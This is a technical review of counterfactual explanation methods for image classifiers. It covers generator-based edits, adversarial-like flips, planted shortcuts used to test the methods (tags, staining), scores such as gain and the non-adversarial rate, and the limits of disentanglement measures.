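That loss can't stop a generator from adding a smile, because this classifier gives the same logit with or without one. In the rest of the training, a penalty on unnecessary changes discourages the smile, but a discriminator trained on images where most people with bright tags are smiling encourages it.

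An exact inverse doesn't prevent the added smile either. Dombrowski and colleagues search for a counterfactual by repeatedly moving the code in the direction that raises the target score fastest:

z ← z + λ · ∂f(g(z))/∂z,

where g is the generator and λ the step size. If g is linear and the codes follow a standard bell curve, one step changes the image by λ · Σ∇f, where Σ is the covariance of the generated images. Multiplying by Σ has the same effect here as in the linear example for O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method, where it lengthened hair along with make-up. Let smile have variance 1, tag brightness have variance 0.1, and their covariance be 0.3. The classifier's gradient (0, 4) then becomes (1.2, 0.4), so the search changes smile three times as much as the tag, although the generator has lost no information.

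This side effect comes from the same property that makes the edits realistic. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that searching in the latent space shrinks changes in directions in which real images hardly vary, which avoids meaningless noise. The shrinking comes from multiplying by Σ, which also spreads each change to whatever usually accompanies it.

In *ECINN*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) make the classifier itself invertible, as Sixt and colleagues did. To move an image from class p to class q, they subtract the average features of images classified as p from the average for q, add a multiple of the difference to the image's features, and run the network backwards. They tested this on handwritten digits, giving each image a random new label and marking that label with a white dot in one of ten corner pixels. In the published examples, the dot moved to the position for the new class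 and the digit stayed the same.

The test shows that the method can leave an irrelevant feature unchanged when that feature is independent of the label. It doesn't cover features that vary together, like the smile and the tag. On faces, Hvilshøj and colleagues found that their edits for a lipstick classifier changed the whole face and closely matched those for a make-up classifier. They concluded that the lipstick classifier had learned to detect make-up in general. That may be right, but even if a classifier looked only at lips, the faces it labelled as wearing lipstick would also differ from the others in the rest of their make-up, and the average difference between the two groups would include that make-up.

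### Realistic edits that exploit a quirk

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early and influential paper, noted that researchers on adversarial examples had developed the techniques needed to produce counterfactuals. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls producing counterfactuals and producing adversarial examples formally equivalent, since both look for the closest image that the classifier assigns to another class.

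Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, define both counterfactuals and adversarial examples as altered images x̃ that are close to the original and receive the target class. A counterfactual must also be likely under the distribution of real images, with p_data(x̃) ≥ ε, while an adversarial example must be unlikely, with p_data(x̃) ≤ ε. The two therefore differ only in how realistic they are, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Nobody can compute p_data for photographs, so Vaeth and colleagues use a generator's distribution instead. In practice, which altered images count as explanations therefore depends on a second network.

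Requiring edits to look realistic does rule out the most obvious failures. Dombrowski and colleagues show two edits of a dark-haired face, both of which a classifier labels blond with a probability of about 0.99. One edit looks like faint noise, and the other changes the face in ways a person can recognise.

But a realistic edit can still exploit a quirk of the classifier. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that some attacks on classifiers also use generators to stay close to the training data. In their 2025 paper on SCE, Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier's score has small local irregularities even among realistic images. For example, slightly changing the shading of a cheek might flip the prediction for one face even though shading has no consistent effect on other faces. A search for the smallest realistic change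 is likely to find such irregularities. SCE therefore follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier, and checks whether the edit also flips the original classifier's prediction.

In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. It should be realistic, very similar images should also receive the new class, and the change should point straight across the main local decision boundary. They can't check these conditions directly for photographs, so they test whether each flip also occurs in the separately trained copy of the classifier. But a copy trained on the same photographs would probably use the name tags too, so the misleading smile edit would pass this test.

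Common quality measures can also favour poor counterfactuals. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that measures of realism behave in unintended ways on tiny, adversarial-like changes. In a later comparison on handwritten digits, REVISE, which searches a VAE's latent space, had the best FID and the smallest pixel changes of all the methods, but only 2% of its images reached the intended class.

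### A mirror in the classifier's feature space

That comparison comes from Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, a September 2025 paper that introduced a method called Mirror-CFE. They argue that a separate encoder can't show how a classifier decides, so they use the classifier's own features z and treat the decision boundary as a mirror. With s as the signed distance from z to the boundary and ŵ as the unit vector perpendicular to it, they move to

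z(k) = z − 2k·s·ŵ.

At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are the original features reflected across it, which swaps the two classes' scores. If the logit starts at 2, it is −1 at k = 0.75. A generator trained with the frozen classifier produces the image for each k.

In the name-tag example, the step in feature space would be correct, because a feature for smiling would have no weight and wouldn't change. The generator could still draw a smile, since smiles usually accompany bright tags. If smiles don't affect the classifier's features, encoding the new image wouldn't reveal the mistake.

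The classifier's features were also too coarse for detailed photographs, so the generated images were blurred. Chowdhury and colleagues solved this by passing information from the classifier's earlier layers to the generator through an extra module that edits it. This makes the images sharper, but they no longer depend only on the features that determine the class.

The classifier assigned at least 99% of the edited images to the intended class on digits, clothing and blood cells, and 94% on open versus closed mouths. To detect adversarial edits, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred the images and classified them again. On digits, their method's success rate stayed at 99%, while the rate for C3LT, the strongest earlier method, fell from 100% to 79%.

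The blur test misses some adversarial edits. Chowdhury and colleagues say that several of their own examples, including two of the three clothing examples and the blood-cell example, are adversarial at the point where the prediction first flips. Yet images from that point passed the blur test 99% of the time on both datasets. During development, a penalty on distance from the original photograph also led the generator to add invisible noise, even though the classifier was part of its training. The researchers replaced this penalty with one that keeps distances between images in proportion to distances between features.

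### Scores that reward the training objective

Chowdhury and colleagues measure Mirror-CFE's faithfulness directly as the gap between the target class probability and the probability the classifier gives the finished image. The average gap was below 3 percentage points on all three datasets where they reported it. But they trained the generator to make these probabilities agree, so a small gap mainly shows that the training worked. They also report the gap only for their own method, because the others don't set a target probability in advance.

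The same circularity affects any generator trained to move the score. In the name-tag example, a generator could learn to raise the logit by exactly 1.2 on request. Requested and actual scores would correlate perfectly, but viewers would still attribute the change to the smile. Measuring how closely the score follows the request can detect a generator that fails to affect the classifier, but it can't show which visible change moved the score.

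Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, show how much a test can favour a method that resembles it. They work with signals such as heartbeats, not images. Their method uses a generator to replace each part of a signal with a realistic alternative, then ranks the parts by importance. They define faithfulness as the rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each part and the classifier's response when that part is removed. On synthetic signals, their method scored 0.87 when the test also used the generator to remove parts, and all twelve competitors scored below zero. When the test used a neutral filler instead, their method scored −0.18 and the best competitor scored 0.57.

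Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching-to-the-test" and report both results for every method. The two tests agreed better on real heartbeats. Their method led by 0.83 to 0.66 under the generator's removals and scored a respectable 0.37 under the neutral filler, behind the best competitor's 0.52. They also warn that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness without giving better evidence. For image explanations, an edit made without the generator, such as pasting back the original tag, would be a more independent test.

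### Faithful to what the classifier has learned

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) try to define faithfulness without relying on a generator. They start with a handwritten 9 and a simple classifier that is right on more than 90% of digits. Three methods each turn the 9 into an image that the classifier labels a 7 with high probability. One result is almost indistinguishable from the original, one looks adversarial, and the one from REVISE looks like a proper 7. All three change the prediction, so we can't use that change to judge which explains the classifier best.

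They then separate two distributions. A counterfactual x′ for class y is plausible if it could have come from the real images of that class, p(x|y). It is faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x|y), the distribution that the classifier itself has implicitly learned for the class. To estimate the second distribution, they define an image's energy as its negative logit,

E_θ(x|y) = −logit_y(x), with p_θ(x|y) ∝ exp(−E_θ(x|y)).

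A high logit therefore means low energy and high probability. To draw samples, they start from random pixels and repeat

x ← x − (ε²/2)·∇E_θ(x|y) + ε·r,

where r is random noise and ε sets the step size. Each step pushes the image towards a higher logit, and the noise keeps the samples varied. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real images of the class.

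For the tag classifier, the energy is −4 × (tag brightness). Two faces with equally bright tags have the same energy whether or not they smile, so the energy neither favors nor penalizes adding a smile. A separate penalty on distance from the original discourages it.

The method of Altmeyer and colleagues, ECCCo, combines both in one objective:

classification loss + λ₁·distance + λ₂·energy + λ₃·uncertainty.

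The last term favours images that the classifier confidently assigns to one class. The table gives their results on handwritten digits, where lower values are better. The baseline only searches for a nearby image in the target class.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, simple network | Implausibility, simple network | Unfaithfulness, convolutional network | Implausibility, convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
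| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Baseline | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |

On the simple network, ECCCo is slightly more faithful than REVISE but much less plausible. On the convolutional network, a type designed for images, their faithfulness scores are equal to three decimal places. These results are weak support for ECCCo on images. The faithfulness measure also favours ECCCo, because the samples used to calculate it come from the same energy function that ECCCo minimises.

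The conflict between plausibility and faithfulness is clearer in data on house prices. For a set of simple networks, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 3.69 against 3.96 for REVISE, but its implausibility was 1.94 against 0.58. For networks that had also learned to model the data, both methods scored about 1.4 on unfaithfulness and had similar implausibility. Plausibility and faithfulness therefore need not conflict when what the classifier has learned about a class resembles the real class. An auditor can't assume this resemblance, because testing for it is part of the audit.

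### Moving past the classifier's boundary

Some researchers deliberately favour the real class over the classifier's version of it. For example, He and Gori make their edits without a classifier, which they present as a way to avoid classifier biases such as sensitivity to shortcuts. But an auditor wants to find those biases, and He and Gori's edits would be the same whether the classifier used the tag or the smile.

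*LeapFactual*, from October 2025, uses the classifier but aims to avoid being limited by its mistakes. Its method trains a network to remove class information from an image's latent code and then add information about another class. Many small steps blend the two classes until the classifier's prediction flips. Further steps add more of the target class, to move past the classifier's boundary towards the true boundary between the classes. The paper calls the result a "reliable" counterfactual.

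On handwritten digits, the classifier assigned 98.7% of the edited images to the intended class, and 99.1% after the extra steps. The figure was 82.8% for searching an ordinary latent space and 94.2% for a generator conditioned on the classifier's output. The extra steps also changed the digits more, raising the average relative change in a digit's area from 17% to 23%.

A second experiment used galaxy photographs and a weak classifier trained on a fifth of the data. Adding a full set of ordinary counterfactuals to its training images lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. This suggests the reliable counterfactuals are closer to the true classes, as intended.

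Edits that make better training images are not necessarily more faithful to the weak classifier. In the name-tag example, the true boundary separates smiling from unsmiling faces, so a reliable edit should add an unmistakable smile. That edit would make a better training image but a more misleading explanation. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues more generally that an explanation of a model explains the real process only if the model preserves that process's essential structure.

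*LeapFactual* suggests that reliable counterfactuals could help identify shortcuts, but leaves this for future work. To try this, one could compare the image at which the prediction first flips with the final, reliable one. If the classifier already predicts "smiling" when the mouth has barely moved, something else in the image may have changed the prediction.

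## Tests with a known shortcut in the training data

Nobody knows beforehand which features a classifier trained on ordinary photographs uses, so a prediction that flips when the mouth has barely moved is only a hint about them. Researchers can know part of the answer in advance if they plant a shortcut. They choose training images in which an irrelevant feature nearly always appears with the class, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did with hair and smiles, and then check whether an explanation method reveals that feature.

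Planting a shortcut lets researchers partly check an explanation, because a good explanation should show the planted feature if the classifier relies on it. The researchers still don't know which other features the classifier uses, or how it weighs the planted feature against the one it was meant to use.

### Checking that the classifier uses the shortcut

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, planted a copyright tag in CelebA. (Clever-Hans predictors are classifiers that rely on shortcuts, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.) They took 40,000 faces, half of them blond, and pasted the tag into the bottom right corner at varying opacity, independently of hair colour. From these they drew a training set of 16,000 faces in which the tag correlated with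 hair colour, perfectly so in the strictest version. They made two more versions with a shift in brightness or colour instead of the tag.

The resulting classifiers were nearly perfect on other images chosen in the same way. On test images where the shortcut and hair colour varied independently, accuracy fell to as little as 50%. A classifier that uses only the tag should score exactly 50%, because it is right on two of the test set's four equal groups (blond or not, with the tag or without), those where tag and hair match, and wrong on the other two. Guessing would also give 50%, but most of the errors fell in the two mismatched groups.

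A correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that a classifier will rely on it. Before the fireboat experiment, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on unfiltered photographs of fireboats and lifeboats. Other researchers had already documented the water jet as a shortcut for fireboats, yet this classifier was right on 99.6% to 100% of held-out images, including fireboats with no jet. The researchers had to filter the training set before the classifier made mistakes worth repairing. An explanation of the first classifier that didn't show the jet might therefore have been correct.

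Other classifiers rely only partly on the shortcut. Bender and Morik report 74.3% accuracy on balanced test images for a blond-hair classifier whose training data matched hair to gender in 98% of cases. A classifier that used only gender would have scored 50%, so this one must also use the hair or something correlated with it, and an explanation that showed only gender would be incomplete.

The most direct check is to change only the shortcut in an image and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Sixt and colleagues could do this with the block animals in their Two4Two dataset because a program drew them. The same check works for a tag pasted onto an image, and it doesn't require a generator.

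### Three shortcuts and four methods

In the June 2025 paper that introduced SCE, Bender and colleagues used three planted shortcuts.

In Square, the synthetic dataset from the DiDAE experiments, the classifier should detect whether the small square's brightness is above 0.5, but the background's brightness usually predicts the same label, and the background covers far more pixels. In the tagged version of CelebA, the classifier should detect smiling, and the shortcut is a copyright tag. For the tumour classifier, the researchers took all the malignant tissue patches in Camelyon17 from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the shortcut is each hospital's staining.

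The classifiers seem to learn these shortcuts. A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025), trained classifiers on similar versions of the three datasets. On balanced test images, accuracy was 51.1% for Square, 51.3% for tagged CelebA and 55.3% for Camelyon17.

All four methods in the June comparison use the classifier's gradient to find an edit and a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. DiME adds noise to the image once, then uses the gradient to guide the noise removal. FastDiME is a faster variant that is also meant to limit how much of the image changes. ACE adds new noise and removes it at every step, then restores the original pixels in some regions.

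SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer) builds on ACE but follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier. It restores original pixels at every step instead of once at the end. It also makes several counterfactuals per photograph and prevents later ones from reusing earlier changes. If the first counterfactual removes a bow tie, the second has to keep the bow tie and change something else, such as a hat.

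### Scoring the counterfactuals

Bender and colleagues score the methods in six ways. The first is the familiar flip rate, FR = N_flipped / N_total. As in the DiDAE tests, they also train a copy of the classifier from a different random start to reproduce the original's outputs, a process called distillation. The non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that carry over to the copy:

NA = N_carried over / N_flipped.

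The dominant rate applies where two features compete, such as the square and its background. R_true is how often the dominant feature prevails over the other in the classifier's decisions, and R_actual is how often the dominant feature changes in the counterfactuals:

DR = R_actual / R_true.

If the background prevails in 90% of cases but changes in only 45% of the counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 50%. A rate above 100% means the counterfactuals change the dominant feature too often. In 2026, Bender and colleagues replaced this score with one that penalises changing the dominant feature either too often or too rarely.

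Sparsity and diversity need an encoder e that turns an image into a few meaningful numbers, such as scores for CelebA's 40 attributes. Write Δ = e(x) − e(x̃) for the difference between the original image x and the counterfactual x̃. Then

Sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|),

where the average leaves out the largest change. An edit that changes one attribute by 0.8 and the others by 0.1 each has a sparsity of 0.875. Diversity compares two counterfactuals of the same photograph:

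Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂).

It is 0 when both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 when they change entirely different ones.

Gain, the repair score from the DiDAE experiments, uses accuracy (Acc) on test images without the planted correlation:

Gain = (Acc_after − Acc_before) / (1 − Acc_before).

### Repairing the classifier

The retraining procedure is counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender and colleagues proposed in 2023. The 2025 version works as follows:

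1. Make a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Ask a teacher whether the edit changed the proper feature, such as the smile.
3. If it did, discard the edited image. If it didn't, add the image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

The teacher can be a person, but most experiments use an oracle, a second classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. If both classifiers give an edited image the same label, the image is discarded. For example, if an edit strengthens the tag on an unsmiling face, the faulty classifier may switch its prediction to "smiling" while the oracle still predicts "not smiling". The image is then added to the training set as an unsmiling face with a strong tag, a combination the set lacked.

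This makes gain a stricter test than the flip rate. In the earlier name-tag example, a misleading edit added a smile and slightly brightened the tag. An oracle would see the smile and agree with the new prediction, so the image would be discarded. Only edits that change the shortcut without changing the smile produce useful training images. Gain therefore gives some evidence about which visible change flipped the prediction.

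The oracle test doesn't completely isolate the shortcut, because an edit that changed the tag and also darkened the hair would pass. Retraining on such images could remove the classifier's reliance on the tag, even though a viewer might have thought the classifier relied on the hair.

### Flips that don't carry over

The table gives the June 2025 results, in per cent, for tagged CelebA and Camelyon17. ResNet-18 is a small convolutional network, and ViT-16B is a vision transformer.

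| Data and classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged CelebA, ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Tagged CelebA, ViT-16B | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 87.5 | −0.4 |
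| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 30.9 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

The most important contrast is between DiME and SCE on tagged CelebA with ResNet-18. They look about equally good by flip rate, at 88.5% for DiME and 94.0% for SCE. But only 12.4% of DiME's flips carried over to the copy, compared with all of SCE's. Retraining on DiME's images removed 3.0% of the classifier's errors, compared with 69.6% for SCE's.

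The flip rate is misleading for the transformer and for Camelyon17. DiME had the highest flip rate in both cases, but retraining on its images made both classifiers slightly worse.

DiME did much better on the ordinary smile classifier, whose data had no tag. It flipped the classifier's prediction for every image, and 91.0% of the flips carried over. An evaluation on plain CelebA smiles, a common test case in this field, would have missed the problem. Perhaps a classifier that has learned to use the tag hardly responds to the mouth, so a search that doesn't find the tag finds only faint patterns that a single network responds to.

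### Results on Square

The Square results, again in per cent, include an ablation, in which Bender and colleagues removed one part of SCE at a time.

| Method | Flip rate | Gain | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 3.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 9.3 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.4 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | −3.3 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 87.9 | 1.6 |
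| SCE | 100.0 | 93.4 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| SCE without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 32.8 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| SCE without the limits on change | 100.0 | 68.7 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| SCE without smoothing | 2.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| SCE without locking | 98.0 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 |

SCE does much better than the other three methods on this test. Its counterfactuals visibly change the background, which is the correct change for this classifier. The other methods rarely change the background, and the researchers suggest this is because the methods get stuck where the classifier's score is flat.

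ACE has a perfect non-adversarial rate and the highest sparsity of the four methods, but it flipped only 3.4% of the images and produced no gain. Every score except the flip rate and gain is computed only on successful flips, so a method can score well by flipping a few easy images. SCE without smoothing has a perfect sparsity score for the same reason.

Smoothing matters most in the ablation, since without it the search almost never flips a prediction. Removing the diffusion model reduces the non-adversarial rate to 41.4%, as expected if the generator mainly blocks adversarial noise. Locking matters much less, since removing it lowers gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%, although diversity falls from 95.5% to 7.4%. Square has a single planted shortcut, so one kind of edit is enough for the repair, and a high gain there is poor evidence that a method can find several causes.

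### What else could raise the gain

Retraining on extra images could improve accuracy even if the images didn't explain the classifier. Bender and colleagues tested this in the follow-up by adding images that a diffusion model had altered without using the classifier. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 63.1% on tagged CelebA but only from 51.1% to 54.9% on Square, and it didn't improve on the other three datasets.

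In the same follow-up, DiME's counterfactuals raised accuracy on tagged CelebA to 62.1% and FastDiME's raised it to 60.6%. Both were slightly below the baseline from arbitrary alterations.

The oracle also improves the classifier, because it has learned from data without the shortcut and its decisions transfer some of what it learned. Counterfactual knowledge distillation raised accuracy even when the researchers had planted no correlation. They conclude that the oracle was also correcting for other, unknown shortcuts. This may help the classifier, but it means the gain no longer measures only whether the explanation revealed the planted feature.

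They also tried a teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, and on Square this reduced the classifier to chance. The result shows that the teacher's decisions matter, but it is weak evidence about the explanations, since wrong labels can ruin any training set. Comparing explainers under the same oracle is a better control, because every method then benefits from the oracle's knowledge and the extra training. A large difference in gain, like the one between DiME and SCE, then has to come from the images.

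Even then, a good training image isn't quite the same as a good explanation. In the 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues continued each edit until the classifier gave the new class a probability of 0.8, because retraining on images right on the decision boundary hardly changes the classifier. A person might learn more from the first image in each edit that changes the classifier's prediction.

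A classifier can also be repaired without anyone understanding the images. In one of the 2023 examples, the shortcut was a small shift in brightness. Retraining worked, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious from the images what the classifier had been using or what changed afterwards. When the teacher is an oracle, gain doesn't measure whether a viewer would draw the right conclusion. Human teachers also improved the classifier on Square, where the changes are easy to see.

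### How well the scores agree

If the non-adversarial rate measures faithfulness and gain depends on faithfulness, the rate and gain should rise together. On tagged CelebA with ResNet-18, the four methods rank in the same order on both measures. On the transformer and on Camelyon17, the rankings match for the best two methods but differ for the worst two. On Square, the two rankings are unrelated, mainly because of ACE.

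The correlation across all 16 pairs of scores is about 0.63, but much of it comes from SCE doing well on both. Without SCE's four results, it falls to about 0.24. Multiplying the non-adversarial rate by the flip rate, which corrects for methods that flip very few images, raises the overall correlation to 0.86 but leaves it at about 0.25 without SCE. SCE was the best method by both scores in June 2025, but the non-adversarial rate poorly predicts how the other methods rank.

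Later experiments weaken the link further. The same research group has reported gain on Square four times. The October 2025 column is calculated from the accuracies in the follow-up, and the October 2026 column gives averages over four runs.

| Method | June 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
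| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 8.8 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.6 |

SCE ranks first every time, and its gain is stable. The other methods' results vary so much that I would not draw conclusions from a single low figure.

 

DiME's non-adversarial rate on Square rose only from 28.4% to 32.7% between the first and last of these experiments, while its gain rose from 9.3% to 69.1%. So a method can produce enough good images for a repair even when most of its flips don't carry over. ACE's October 2026 average has a standard deviation as large as the average, so ACE worked in some runs and failed in others.

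SCE's lead over ACE on tagged CelebA also nearly disappeared in the October 2025 follow-up. Retraining on ACE's counterfactuals gave 79.4% accuracy and retraining on SCE's gave 79.6%, although in June almost half of ACE's flips had failed to carry over. SCE kept its lead over DiME.

### Is a flip that fails to carry over unfaithful?

Suppose a faint pattern on the cheek flips the classifier's output but not that of its copy, another network trained to do the same job. If an explanation shows this pattern, it is faithful in the plain sense of showing what changed the classifier's output. The non-adversarial rate still counts the explanation as a failure because the copy's output did not flip. To that extent, the rate measures how robust a flip is.

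Bender and colleagues define fidelity this way because they want explanations to leave out the local irregularities in a classifier's score. This is sensible for finding shortcuts, but someone worried about deliberate attacks on the classifier would want to see those irregularities too.

In 2026 Bender and colleagues pointed out that a flip can also carry over because of a meaningless pattern that changes the prediction of every network trained on the same data. They suspect this is why nearly all of SCE's masks and textures on the blond-hair classifier carried over despite the low gain. They now treat gain as the main score, though they call it "coarse and teacher-dependent".

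The test's design may favour SCE. SCE uses one distilled copy of the classifier to search for edits, and the non-adversarial rate is then measured on another. Edits that work on one copy seem more likely to work on a second. SCE also does well on gain, which doesn't have this bias.

The group that invented SCE also chose the scores, the datasets and the settings for the competing methods. Square suits SCE especially well because the square and the background occupy separate parts of the image, and SCE's locking works on regions. Other researchers have described similar faults in earlier methods. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches in a generator's latent space can collapse into adversarial edits, and that standard scores hide some of these failures. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*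 criticises edits that are spread widely over the image, because viewers may read into them what they already believe. Both papers support the diagnosis, but neither independently repeats the June 2025 comparison.

### Methods without separate dimensions

None of the four methods in that comparison moves along separate latent dimensions. ACE, DiME and FastDiME search for one edit at a time, and repeated attempts differ only by chance. SCE deliberately produces different edits by locking earlier changes, so its second edit for one face may not correspond to its second edit for another. The results show that a generator and a high flip rate are not enough for a faithful explanation, but they do not show whether disentangled dimensions do better.

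In the same repair test in 2026, DiDAE, which does have separate directions, came second to SCE on Square but ahead of it on blond hair. The difference between the two shortcuts could explain these results. A mask can lock the background while the square changes, but signs of gender are spread over the same face as the hair, so a direction for each attribute is more useful there than a mask.

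## Tests of whether one dimension changes one attribute

A direction for each attribute is useful only if moving along it changes that attribute and nothing else. If a "beard" dimension also makes the jaw look more masculine, a rise in a gender classifier's logit doesn't show which change caused it. Most measures of isolation come from research on generative models that had no classifier to explain, so they only partly answer this question.

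### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, the measure on which VAE-CE beat its baseline. It needs images whose attributes are already known. For an attribute v, it is

gap(v) = [ I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v) ] / H(v).

H(v) is the entropy of the attribute v, or our uncertainty about it before we see the latent code. I(z; v) is the mutual information, or how much knowing the latent dimension z reduces that uncertainty. The formula compares the two dimensions most informative about v, and the final score averages the gap between them over all attributes.

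If half the faces in a dataset have beards, the entropy of "beard" is 1 bit. If the most informative dimension carries 0.7 bits about beards and the second most informative carries 0.2, the gap is (0.7 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.5. If both carried the same amount, the gap would be 0, however large that amount was. Chen and colleagues subtract the second value to penalise codes that spread an attribute over several dimensions or record it twice.

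The gap measures whether one dimension carries much more information about an attribute than any other dimension does. A traversal isolates an attribute only if the dimension carries information about no other attribute, which the gap doesn't test. For example, if one dimension carries 0.7 bits about beards and 0.7 bits about gender, and no other dimension carries more than 0.2 bits about either, both attributes have a gap of at least 0.5. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies the measure to sequences such as movement paths, reports that the gap can become large when a model encodes every factor in a single dimension.

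Dimensions that each encode a single attribute can also score badly. Suppose half the faces are male, and beards appear on 90% of the male faces and 10% of the others. One dimension perfectly encodes beards and another gender. Because the two attributes are correlated, the gender dimension carries 0.53 bits of information about beards, so the gap is only 0.47. A single dimension with four settings, one for each combination of beard and gender, would score 1 if no other dimension encoded either attribute.

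The calculation doesn't involve the classifier under test, so a VAE gets the same score whether the classifier responds to beards, gender or wall colour. The gap also measures how an encoder maps images to latent values, whereas a traversal depends on how the generator turns latent values into images.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six measures of disentanglement, including this one. Five tended to rank models similarly, though how closely depended on the dataset. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each dimension depends on at most one attribute and so comes closer to testing whether a traversal changes only one attribute. A high score on one of the other measures is therefore weak evidence that a traversal will do so.

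### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee disentangled dimensions from unlabelled images without assumptions about the model and the data.

Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose an object's size s and angle t vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define two new dimensions:

u = (s + t) / √2 and v = (s − t) / √2.

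The pairs (s, t) form a round cloud when plotted. Changing to u and v only rotates and flips the cloud, so u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second generator could take u and v, work out s and t from them, and draw the same images equally often. But one step along u changes both size and angle by 0.71. Because the two generators produce identical images, training on the images can't determine which one is learned. More generally, the theorem shows that any set of independent dimensions has infinitely many equivalent sets in which every new dimension mixes all the old ones.

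A network's design may still happen to favour the clean version. To see how often it does, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good models. When settings chosen on one dataset were used on another, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 59.3% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

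Someone auditing a classifier with a VAE trained on unlabelled X-rays can't tell which training runs, if any, produced dimensions that each change only one attribute. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this problem in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. Their counterfactual method, DiVE, searches the latent space of a VAE for edits that change the classifier's output, and they rely on a type of VAE that had scored well in earlier experiments.

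Pairs of images can remove the ambiguity. If two images show the same object at different angles, only one dimension of the clean code changes, while both u and v change in the mixed code. A training rule that keeps the code for unchanged factors fixed would therefore rule out u and v. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that knowing how many factors differ within each pair is enough, without knowing which. The proof assumes unlimited data, independent factors and images from which every factor can be recovered. Their practical method doesn't need the number, because it treats the dimensions that differ least between the two codes as shared. In a study of 15,000 models, the method reliably learned disentangled dimensions.

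VAE-CE gets this kind of help from pairs of characters that differ by one line. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a theory of which kinds of partial labelling guarantee disentanglement.

### Beards and gender

In the example with size and angle, the two factors varied independently. When attributes occur together, training actively works against clean dimensions.

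A VAE samples its latent dimensions independently. If one dimension controlled beards and another controlled gender, the generator would produce bearded women far more often than they appear in the photographs. Dimensions that mix the two attributes can match the photographs better. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when factors are correlated, such a model can match the data perfectly only if its dimensions are entangled.

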